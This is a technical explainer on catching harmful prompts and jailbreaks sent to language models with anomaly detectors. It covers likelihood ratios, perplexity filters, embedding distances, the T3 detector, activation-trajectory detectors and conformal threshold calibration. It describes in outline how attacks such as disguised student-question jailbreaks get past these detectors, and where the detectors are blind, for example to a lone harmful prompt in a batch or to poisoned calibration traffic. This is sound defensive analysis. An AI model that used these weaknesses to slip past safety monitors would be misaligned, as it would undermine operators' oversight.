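The last factor is the overall ratio of harmful inputs to safe ones, which is the same for every x. The ranking therefore depends only on the first factor, a likelihood ratio, which is how often the text occurs among harmful inputs divided by how often it occurs among safe ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score can achieve higher recall at the same false positive rate.

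An anomaly detector estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability among safe inputs. It has no harmful examples from which to estimate the numerator, the input's probability among harmful inputs, so it treats the numerator as constant and ranks inputs by how rare they are among safe ones. Harmful inputs are not spread evenly over everything people might write, so the numerator varies and this ranking can be wrong.

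In an invented example, a certain question about poisons makes up one in a million safe inputs and one in ten thousand harmful ones. A friendly message in an unusual dialect makes up one in a billion safe inputs and one in ten billion harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is 100 for the question and 0.1 for the message, so the question is a thousand times more suspicious. An anomaly detector would instead treat the message as a thousand times more suspicious, because it is rarer among safe inputs.

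A high likelihood ratio doesn't prove that an input is harmful. If one input in a thousand is harmful, the question has only about a 9% chance of being harmful, and the message has about a 0.01% chance.

Perplexity corresponds to one particular guess about harmful text. Suppose that harmful inputs consisted of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. Each token would have a probability of 1/V, and the likelihood ratio per token would be

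PPL(x) / V

Since V is fixed, ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by this ratio, so a perplexity filter behaves as if attackers chose tokens at random. Hu and colleagues wrote the same assumption into their formula as u. The assumption describes the nonsense strings well, which explains why the filters of 2023 caught them so well, but it describes insults, scams and recipes for toxins very poorly.

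### Comparing a curated model with a general one

An obvious improvement is to replace random typing with a better guess at what harmful text looks like. An operator who has no collection of harmful text can use a general model trained on a wide range of web pages, which at least represents human writing outside the curated corpus. The detector then scores an input by its probability under the general model divided by its probability under the curated one. Per token, this ratio equals the curated model's perplexity divided by the general model's.

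The table uses invented figures to show how this would work for a curated model trained on encyclopedias and scientific papers.

| Input | Curated model's perplexity | General model's perplexity | Ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless list of rare chemical names | 90 | 150 | 0.6 |
| Casual, harmless tweet | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Harmful passage in scientific style | 12 | 18 | 0.67 |
| Nonsense string | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1.2 |

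The list of chemicals has a perplexity of 90, which looks suspicious by itself, but the general model's perplexity on it is even higher, so the ratio is low. Difficulties that affect both models equally, such as rare names and the short context at the start of a text, largely cancel in the ratio.

The harmless tweet gets by far the highest score, and the harmful passage gets one of the lowest. The curated model was trained on a great deal of scientific prose, so it predicts the passage better than the general model does. In this case, using a likelihood ratio does not make the curated detector safer, because the ratio measures whether a text is more typical of the web than of the curated corpus, which has little to do with how dangerous the text is.

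The ratio also barely detects the nonsense string, because neither model can predict it. An operator who switched from perplexity to this ratio would lose the ability to reliably detect the one kind of attack that perplexity reliably catches. Running both tests, each with its own threshold, would be better.

To catch the harmful passage, the numerator of the probability ratio must come from a model trained on harmful technical text, while the general model represents safe inputs. Suppose the harmful-text model has a perplexity of 9 on the passage and 500 on the tweet. Lower perplexity means higher probability, so the ratio is the general model's perplexity divided by the harmful-text model's. This gives 18/9 = 2 for the passage and 40/500 = 0.08 for the tweet, so the passage correctly scores higher. Kim and colleagues' web filter uses a similar idea, with a second model trained on tweets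 and spam. But collecting harmful text means choosing which harms to include, so the detector acquires the same blind spots as a guard model.

A ratio could in principle also help where only a few words are dangerous. Suppose a harmful procedure of 300 tokens differs from a safe one by a single compound, whose name is 100 times more likely under the model of harmful text than under the other model. Both models predict the rest about equally well, so those tokens should contribute almost nothing to the logarithm of the ratio, while the compound contributes log 100, or 4.6. The detector should add these contributions rather than average them, because dividing by 300 would shrink the difference to 0.015.

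Two models never assign exactly the same probabilities. If the difference between their log-probabilities for each of the other 299 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.3, and these differences are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.2. The random differences would then be larger than the signal from the compound. Training both models from the same starting point should reduce these differences, since the models would share most of their learned tendencies.

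### Base and fine-tuned models

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared two models that share a starting point. They took a *base model*, which had already trained on a huge variety of text, and trained a copy of it further on the text they wanted to treat as normal. This further training is called *fine-tuning*. Their score is

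S(x) = P_base(x) / P_fine-tuned(x)

Text like the fine-tuning data becomes more probable in the fine-tuned copy, so it gets a lower score than other text. Many companies have already adapted a public model to their own subject, so they have both models and may need no extra training to use the method.

The table gives the AUROC for separating normal from foreign text with a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The first three tests treat posts from online newsgroups as normal. In the last three, both the normal and the foreign texts are requests to automated assistants, but the foreign requests concern different tasks from the normal ones.

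| Foreign text or test | Probability alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Short passages from a reasoning test (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 0.821 | 0.917 |

An AUROC of 0.008 is far worse than chance and means that the foreign sentences almost always looked more normal than the newsgroup posts. The main reason is probably length, because Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the whole text instead of a per-token average, and a short sentence has a much higher total probability than a long post. The table fits this explanation, since the AUROC rises as the foreign texts get longer. Perplexity would remove most of this effect, so the first two rows exaggerate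 the advantage of the ratio.

The requests to assistants give a fairer comparison, because all the texts are short. The foreign requests also differ from the normal ones mainly in meaning, which is harder to detect. The ratio still did better on all three sets. On SNIPS, where the foreign requests were about the weather and restaurant bookings, FPR@95 fell from 39.1% to 2.9%. On CLINC150 it fell only from 53.8% to 38.4%, so an operator catching 95% of the foreign requests would still flag more than a third of the normal ones.

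Even these tests are easier than separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Requests about the weather contain words like "rain" and "forecast" that rarely appear in requests to rate a book, whereas a harmful chemistry question may share nearly all its vocabulary with a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues also assume that foreign text is meaningful human language, so their results don't show how well the ratio would work on nonsense strings.

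The researchers' closest test to harm detection used spam. The ratio worked reasonably well when they had fine-tuned a model only on legitimate messages. When they also fine-tuned the other model on spam, so that the numerator directly represented the unwanted text, the ratio was competitive with the best specialised spam detectors. This improvement is expected from Bayes' rule, but spam is plentiful and repetitive, and a developer may have very few examples of a new kind of attack.

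Short questions contained too few words for the ratio to work well, so Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer each question first, then scored the question and answer together. They used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it divided 30 states by 50 and eventually answered 30. Such a strange reply is much better evidence that the question is outside the model's subject than the question's few ordinary words are. A chat assistant could use the same method on short prompts, but it would have to generate a reply before deciding whether to block the prompt. Also, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions outside the model's subject, and a capable assistant might answer a harmful question as fluently as a harmless one.

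## Scoring an input by its distance from typical prompts

A typo can raise a text's perplexity more than reversing its meaning does. Embeddings depend less on exact wording, so comparing them may be a better way to find prompts with unusual content. Such a detector computes embeddings for a large set of safe prompts and flags any new prompt whose embedding is far from theirs. Some detectors compare a model's internal activations instead.

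### Centres, neighbours and boundaries

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the average of the safe embeddings, but this ignores the shape of the safe set. *Mahalanobis distance* takes the shape into account:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the new embedding, μ is the average of the safe embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates rise and fall together.

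Suppose prompts have two coordinates, one measuring how technical a prompt is and the other how formal. (Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings.) Among safe prompts, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because technical prompts tend to be formal. A very technical, very formal prompt at (2, 2) and a very technical, very casual one at (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, so only the casual prompt looks unusual.

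Mahalanobis distance works best when the safe prompts form a single oval cloud. If half of them are about cooking and half about programming, the average lies in the gap between the two groups, and a bizarre prompt in that gap could get a low score. A *nearest-neighbour* detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the k-th closest safe prompt:

s(h) = ‖z − z_k‖

where z is the new embedding scaled to length 1 and z_k is the scaled embedding of that neighbour. If k is 5, a prompt gets a low score only when at least five safe prompts are close to it. The drawback is that the operator has to store the safe embeddings and search them for every new prompt.

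A *one-class classifier* learns a boundary around the safe examples. The best-known type, the one-class support vector machine, lets the operator choose roughly what share of the safe training examples may fall outside the boundary, such as 5%. Another type, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags inputs that end up alone after only a few splits.

If points have 1,024 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, about 90% of the points lie between 30.8 and 33.2 from the centre, and almost none lie near it. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, follow this pattern closely. The average embedding is therefore unlike the embedding of a typical prompt.

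### How fine-tuning changes the geometry

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that fine-tuning can make a model's embeddings worse, so a company may not get the best embeddings by fine-tuning a model on its own text. They used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, treated posts from online newsgroups as normal, and tested whether the two distances could pick out text from seven other datasets, including film reviews and requests to assistants.

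Without fine-tuning, both Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours gave an AUROC of at least 0.988 on all seven datasets. After the researchers trained RoBERTa in the standard way to sort the newsgroup posts by topic, the AUROC fell to between 0.92 and 0.98. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the newsgroup posts, the best fine-tuned version also accepted 24.8% of the short passages from a reasoning test, while the original model accepted none of them.

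Fine-tuning hurts detection because it teaches the model to separate topics. In the original RoBERTa, the average embeddings of different newsgroup topics were only about 1.5 degrees apart, so all the posts formed one tight cluster and foreign text fell outside it. Fine-tuning moved the topics about 91 degrees apart. A foreign passage belongs to none of them, but the model still maps it toward the most similar ones, so it lands between their clusters. Longer fine-tuning made detection worse. With one training method, the AUROC on the reasoning passages fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

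The result reversed when normal and foreign text came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by topic and treated some topics as foreign. The original model's AUROC was only 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 with nearest neighbours. Fine-tuning on the normal topics raised these to 0.877 and 0.925.

An untuned model's embeddings show very clearly which dataset a text came from, but they show much less about how texts in the same dataset differ, such as messages sent to one chat assistant.

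### How Trust The Typical works

The best argument for modelling only safe use is T3, a detector that Ganguly and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and named after their paper's title.

The researchers began with about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca and two similar collections, Dolly and OpenAssistant. They used three ready-made embedding models to convert every prompt into an embedding of length 1. They did not fine-tune these models, partly because of Uppaal and colleagues' findings.

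T3 then compares neighbourhoods. Around each safe prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. Around each new prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to reach the k nearest of the *other new prompts* in the same batch. This gives four measures for each embedding model. (The names come from research on image generators, and "recall" here does not mean the share of harmful inputs caught.)

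| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball |
| Density | How many safe prompts' balls contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of safe prompts |
| Recall | The share of safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's ball contains any safe prompt |

The three embedding models together give 12 numbers per prompt. In the last step, T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts, using either a one-class support vector machine or a density model that represents the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. It then flags new prompts whose numbers are improbable. 1,000 safe prompts were enough for an AUROC of about 0.9.

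### What the reported error rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, but their figures appear to measure the reverse, the share of harmful prompts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of safe ones.

Their smallest test had 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, with a reported FPR@95 of 4.35%. That equals 2 out of 46 and matches no whole number out of 250, so the rate appears to be calculated over the harmful prompts. In another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, several of the weakest methods have an F1 of 0.8333. A method that called every prompt safe would get exactly that score if "safe" were treated as the category to be found. Uppaal and colleagues also used this reversed convention, but they stated that they were using it.

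On this reading, the 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, means T3 missed 2.0% of the posts while flagging 5% of the safe prompts. OpenAI's moderation service would have missed 91% of the hateful and offensive tweets at that threshold, rather than flagged 91% of the safe prompts. This reading doesn't change the AUROC figures.

### Where T3 did well and badly

The table gives results for both versions of T3, first the density model and then the one-class classifier. The last column uses the corrected reading.

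| Harmful inputs | AUROC | Missed when flagging 5% of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.989 / 0.994 | 2.5% / 2.0% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 0.987 / 0.991 | 3.7% / 3.5% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.925 / 0.968 | 20.8% / 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.968 / 0.958 | 15.8% / 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 0.759 / 0.862 | 53.6% / 45.4% |
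| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.758 / 0.810 | 67.0% / 58.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.728 / 0.608 | 78.5% / 87.6% |
| XSTest (a test of exaggerated caution) | 0.679 / 0.580 | 81.4% / 87.6% |

T3 was excellent on offensive posts but poor on several sets of fluent requests. On HarmBench, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.89 and missed 36.0% of requests when the researchers used its probabilities as scores.

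The abstract overstates T3's advantage over other detectors. On OffensEval, T3 missed 2.0%, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as a 37-fold improvement on the best alternative, a guard model that missed 75.2%. But in the same table, Perspective, the toxicity classifier used in many filtering studies, missed 51.7%, so the improvement was about 26-fold. Perspective missed 10.7% on the Davidson tweets and 14.1% on Civil Comments, where it did slightly better than T3.

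T3 slowed text generation only slightly when the researchers added it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. It checked the text about every 20 words during generation, which increased generation time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6.0% for 5,000. The language model in this test had only 125 million parameters, and T3's reference set had only 1,000 prompts. With a larger language model, the percentage increase could be smaller because generation itself takes longer, but the model would also leave less of the processor idle for T3 to use.

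### Harmful text or a different source?

In the toxicity tests, T3 could have done well just by distinguishing social media posts and comments from instructions to chat assistants. This is an inference from the design of the tests, but Uppaal and colleagues' results make it plausible, since untuned embeddings separated datasets almost perfectly even in tests unrelated to harm.

The results in specialised fields raise the same suspicion. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that violated policies on computer code or human resources, without having been given those policies. It also performed almost equally well in 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content has a similar geometric signature everywhere. But the safe prompts again came from different datasets than the harmful ones, and a detector that flagged everything from the harmful prompts' datasets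 would have produced the same results.

Some of the paper's other experiments bear on this objection. One used WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes jailbreaks. T3's AUROC on the human-labelled part was 0.86 to 0.89. But the researchers took the safe prompts from their usual instruction datasets, not from WildGuardMix. They also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labelled as harmless requests. The test therefore doesn't show whether T3 could separate harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection.

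The test on OR-Bench is the better reply because its safe and toxic prompts came from the same benchmark. The safe ones were chosen because they sometimes make chat models refuse unnecessarily. T3 had an AUROC of 0.911 to 0.934, and at a threshold that flagged 5% of the safe prompts, it missed 22% to 25% of the toxic ones. This is good evidence that embeddings can reveal more than a prompt's source. But T3 used 3,500 safe OR-Bench prompts as its reference corpus for this test. An operator would need a reference corpus that matches the harmless borderline prompts users actually send about as closely.

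The researchers also tried to make the embeddings reflect harm more directly by adding a safety analysis, written by another language model, to the start of each prompt. This increased the share of toxic prompts that T3 missed on OR-Bench to between 33% and 41%. They think the analyses made harmless borderline prompts look more like harmful ones.

Another experiment tested T3 on HILL, an attack that disguises a harmful request as a student's question, for example by mentioning a chemistry course. T3 missed only 2 of 46 such prompts. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the way these prompts express harmful intent is still unusual, but the student framing could itself be unusual compared with the reference prompts, which came from Dolly. The test included no harmless questions with the same framing, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

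In another test, both groups came from hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired chatbot replies published by the AI company Anthropic. T3 and all the other methods did about as well as chance. The preferred replies, which counted as safe, included a lot of toxic material, such as lists of profanities, and often differed from the rejected replies by only a few words. Because the labels were so unreliable, this result is weak evidence about how well the methods recognize a text's source.

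However, the paper's appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth source of the "safe" reference prompts, alongside the three named in the main text. If T3 did use hh-rlhf, it learned to treat some harmful language as normal, which might explain part of its weakness on harmful questions. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a benchmark for anomaly detectors, whose foreign examples included a category that the model had seen in training. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

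### Dependence on the other prompts in the batch

Two of T3's measures, recall and coverage, depend on which other prompts T3 scores at the same time. They may therefore be much less useful for detecting a single attack among ordinary prompts than they were on the benchmarks, where T3 scored many harmful prompts together.

Suppose that k is 5 and a batch contains one harmful prompt and 999 safe ones that resemble the reference corpus. The ball around the harmful prompt must reach its five nearest neighbours among the 999. Measured from any fixed point, distances to these safe prompts follow the same distribution as distances to the reference prompts. The ball will therefore contain, on average,

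k / n = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

of the reference prompts, *however far away the harmful prompt is*. A distant prompt simply gets a larger ball. Safe prompts also average 0.5%, so recall and coverage say nothing about which prompt is harmful.

If a thousand very similar harmful prompts arrive together, each one's nearest neighbours are other harmful prompts. The balls around these prompts are then tiny and contain no reference prompts, so the whole group stands out. Ganguly and colleagues derived the formula for the average assuming that every prompt in the batch is safe, but their proof also works for a single harmful prompt in a safe batch. That application is an inference, and their experiments do not appear to test it.

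The experiments show how much T3 relies on recall and coverage. With all four measures, it missed 0.1% to 1.6% of the harmful inputs in a set of follow-up tests. Without recall and coverage, it missed 21% to 35%. The AUROC remained about 0.95 to 0.97, so precision and density are still very informative, but the lower miss rates seem to require harmful inputs to arrive in groups.

An operator could score each new prompt alongside a stored batch of safe prompts, but recall and coverage would then be uninformative for the reason above. Adding harmful prompts to the batch would make both measures informative again, but the detector would no longer rely on safe examples alone. Expected recall also depends on batch size. With k still 5, it is 0.5% for a safe prompt in a batch of 1,000 and about 16% in a batch of 32, so T3 would have to learn the normal values for each batch size.

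### Why the standard methods did worse

Ganguly and colleagues say they compared T3 with ten established methods for detecting unusual inputs, although their tables name nine. Most were designed for images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of safe prompts, nearly all the established methods missed more than 90% of the offensive posts and comments.

The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the older methods' poor results. Some of these methods needed the outputs of an image classifier, and the substitute the researchers had trained, which separated safe prompts from synthetic text, might have worked badly. They therefore tried nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance directly on the embeddings. On the posts and comments, nearest neighbours had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 and Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.73, and both still missed more than 80%. The embedding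 model might also have been too small, but models with four and eight billion parameters improved the results only a little. The researchers conclude that the older methods have inherent limits and that T3 succeeds because it uses the local structure of the data.

That explanation rests on ruling out others, and T3 also had trouble with the larger embedding models. Its one-class version missed 39.8% of the OffensEval posts with the eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.0% in the main test, possibly because a single large model had replaced the three small ones. The best results appear to depend heavily on the choice of embeddings.

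The results on AdvBench are even harder to explain by local structure alone. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 and nearest neighbours 0.42, so both tended to rate the harmful requests as more typical than the safe prompts. Short, grammatical requests probably lie near the middle of any collection of instructions. Yet T3 had an AUROC of about 0.96. A likely reason is that many AdvBench requests closely resemble one another, which recall and coverage would detect. Repeating the test with one harmful request in each batch of safe prompts would test this explanation.

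### Detectors that use activations

An embedding model produces one list of numbers for the whole prompt, but a chat model produces activations at every layer. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track which stored prompts are closest to a new one at each layer. They found that harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout. Jailbreaks tend to start near openly harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, perhaps because the attack hides the request from the model's safety training.

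The detector records how highly harmless prompts rank among the new prompt's neighbours at each layer. An isolation forest, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags unusual sequences of ranks. On a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average AUROC over ten kinds of jailbreak was 0.94. One test included harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, the detector caught 95% of the jailbreaks in that test and flagged only 2% of the harmless questions with alarming words.

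This partly answers the objection about source recognition. The ordinary harmless prompts came from Dolly and the alarming but harmless ones from OR-Bench, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar source should have flagged many of the OR-Bench prompts. But the method needs more than benign data, because the defender also needs a small set of known harmful requests to compare prompts with. The researchers also built all the jailbreaks from AdvBench, so the test covers a fairly narrow range of harmful inputs.

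*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that a prompt's activations may not be enough to identify a jailbreak. At the end of many jailbreak prompts, the activations overlapped with those of harmless prompts, and they moved towards the harmful region only as the model wrote its reply. This happened almost at once in Vicuna, an open chat model, but took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama 2. A detector that checks only the input would have to decide before this evidence appeared.

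Their detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to a harmless centre and a harmful one, which the researchers estimated from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. Its score is

r(h) = d_safe(h)² − d_harmful(h)²

If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions, this score equals 2 log [P(h | harmful) / P(h | safe)] plus a constant. That makes it a version of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule, whereas a benign-only detector has only the term for the safe group. When the score stays high for three tokens in a row, Liu and colleagues have a language model read the text and decide whether to stop the reply, because they don't treat geometric closeness as proof of harm.

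### Features that answer a different question

A distance score can only detect differences that the model represents. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic flaw in detectors built on supervised classifiers, models trained to sort inputs into labelled categories. Training teaches such a model features that separate its own categories, but doesn't push it to learn features that separate them from anything else.

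They demonstrated this with a classifier trained on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks. It sorted these with 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance separated photos of dogs from the three training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and no distance formula can recover information that the features don't contain.

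Even when a model's features contain the information needed to detect an unusual input, the detector may measure distance along the wrong directions in the feature space. In tests on four larger image classifiers, Li, Lu and colleagues used examples of the foreign images to choose which directions to measure. This improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of foreign images were worse for others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unusual inputs will look like can't choose the directions in advance.

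A more accurate description of normal data doesn't solve this. In one example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that correctly measures distance from 0 has an AUROC of about 0.86. If the detector wrongly places the centre at an enormous negative number, it scores higher values as more foreign, and its AUROC rises to 0.92, the highest possible in this example. This works because the foreign values happen to be higher, which can't be learned from the normal data.

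Their evidence comes mostly from images, and the argument applies only partly to T3. General embedding models are trained on a wide range of text, so they are less likely to lack the relevant features altogether. But their embeddings also reflect topic, language, length and source, and a detector trained only on safe prompts has no basis for separating the features that matter for safety from those that don't. A model trained only on encyclopedias or scientific papers could have both problems, because it may represent some kinds of abuse poorly and may be best at representing differences in subject and style.

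Developers sometimes try to fix this by training with examples of foreign text. *AP-OOD* can optionally use general web pages as stand-ins for such text. It treats the probability that a text is normal as exp(−d²), where d is the text's distance from normal text, and training reduces d for normal examples and increases it for the web pages. This works only if the stand-ins resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then classified bottles and cans as foreign but often missed hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

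## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

An operator must choose how high a perplexity or distance score has to be before the system flags an input. The operator can set this threshold without any harmful examples, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless inputs. Harmful examples are needed only to measure how many harmful inputs the detector catches.

### Choosing a threshold from harmless traffic

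The simplest way to set the threshold is to score a sample of harmless messages, the *calibration set*, and choose a threshold that only the desired share of them exceed. For a false positive rate of 1%, 99% of the calibration messages should score at or below the threshold. These messages should not come from the reference corpus, since a detector tends to give unusually low scores to text it has already processed.

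*Conformal calibration* adds a small correction to this method and gives a guarantee in return. The operator sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th score as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the target false positive rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags inputs that score above the threshold. If k is larger than n, the usual convention is to make the threshold infinite, as *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) does, so the detector flags nothing. With 1,000 calibration messages and a target of 1%, k is 991. With fewer than 99 messages, k exceeds n, so there is too little data for a 1% target.

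The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration messages and a new harmless message were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new message is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This holds for any scoring method, even one that can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones, because the guarantee covers only false alarms, not recall.

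Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An operator usually has just one set, and its scores may happen to be unusually low. With 100 calibration messages and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest of the 100 scores. The true false positive rate will exceed 2% if all 100 messages happen to come from the lowest-scoring 98% of harmless traffic. The probability of this is 0.98^100, or about 13%, and the operator would then get more than twice as many false alarms as planned until the next calibration. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter method that limits this risk, although it can lower recall.

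In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with a classifier that detects phishing and spam emails. With a target of 1%, the false positive rate averaged 0.6%. Its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points for calibration sets of 100 emails and 0.2 for sets of 1,000. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 harmless examples.

Meeting the target can greatly reduce recall if a detector produces only a few different scores. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that each email was phishing, it gave only ten different answers. Conformal calibration had to choose a threshold from those ten, and recall fell from 88.7% with an ordinary threshold to 56.4%. Perplexity and embedding distance take many more values, so they should mostly avoid this problem.

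### When the traffic changes

Exchangeability fails when harmless traffic changes after calibration, for example because an assistant becomes available in a new country. Bista and colleagues give an upper limit of α + ε on the false positive rate, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic. This distance is the largest possible difference between the shares of old and new traffic that fall into any one category. If 5% of harmless messages are of an entirely new kind, a false positive rate of 1% could rise to almost 6%.

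Moving a detector from a curated dataset to real users can cause a larger change in its false-positive rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) retested the detector by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues that tracks a prompt's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, the curated instruction dataset, then ran it on harmless messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. It flagged 12% to 27% of these messages, depending on the language model. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, so chance could have moved the rate by a few points, but not by this much.

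On Llama 2, the detector caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks at that threshold, but it also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless messages. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the detector on real messages, it raised fewer false alarms but missed a large share of some kinds of jailbreak.

An operator should therefore calibrate on recent messages from the system the detector will protect, and recalibrate after any change to the scoring model or the reference corpus. Some of these messages will be harmful. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination usually raises the threshold, which reduces both false alarms and recall. If one message in a thousand is harmful and the target false-alarm rate is 1%, the effect should be small. An attacker could make it larger by sending many strange messages during calibration, so it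 makes sense to limit how many calibration messages come from any one account.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A detector with 95% recall catches 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only 4.5% of its alarms are correct. If its false positive rate is 45%, it flags 449,550 harmless prompts, and only about one alarm in 470 is correct.

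In general, if π is the share of inputs that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%.

Harmful inputs usually make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic, so benchmarks overstate how often a detector's alarms are right. In Bista and colleagues' main test, about half the emails were phishing or spam, and 99.2% of one classifier's alarms were right. When they reduced that share to 2%, only 70.7% of the classifier's alarms were right, although its recall and false positive rate had not changed.

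Whether 20,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant refuses every flagged prompt, 20,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If a person reviews each one for a minute, the reviews take about 333 hours a day. A second automatic check would cost much less than human review. An operator can also use several thresholds, as Bista and colleagues do. Their system blocks an email only if it scores higher than about 99.5% of legitimate ones, and sends less extreme cases to human reviewers.

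### What AUROC hides

AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, so it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. It also gives very little weight to the low false positive rates that operators need. AUROC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range. Whether a detector catches every harmful prompt or none at those rates therefore changes its AUROC by at most 0.001.

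The table shows how AUROC relates to the number of false alarms in the example above, assuming that scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves with the same spread and that the threshold catches 95% of harmful prompts.

| AUROC | False positive rate | False alarms per day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.895 | 45% | 449,550 | 0.2% |
| 0.950 | 25% | about 248,000 | 0.4% |
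| 0.996 | 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.9996 | 0.1% | 999 | 49% |

If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 must flag about a quarter of harmless prompts to catch 95% of harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall is about 22%. Real scores rarely follow such distributions, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a strict threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found kinds of jailbreak for which a detector had a high AUROC but poor recall at a low false positive rate. They recommend reporting recall for each kind of attack at a fixed low false positive rate, measured on realistic traffic.

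### How many harmless samples a test needs

Checking that a false positive rate is very low takes a lot of harmless text. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent samples is (1 − f)^n. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 samples, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if a detector raises no alarms on 3,000 harmless samples, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if there are no alarms in n samples, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is roughly 3/n.

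A few false alarms raise the limit considerably. Three in 3,000 samples give an observed rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.26%. A test with only 100 harmless prompts can't show that the false-alarm rate is below about 3%, even if none of them triggers an alarm.

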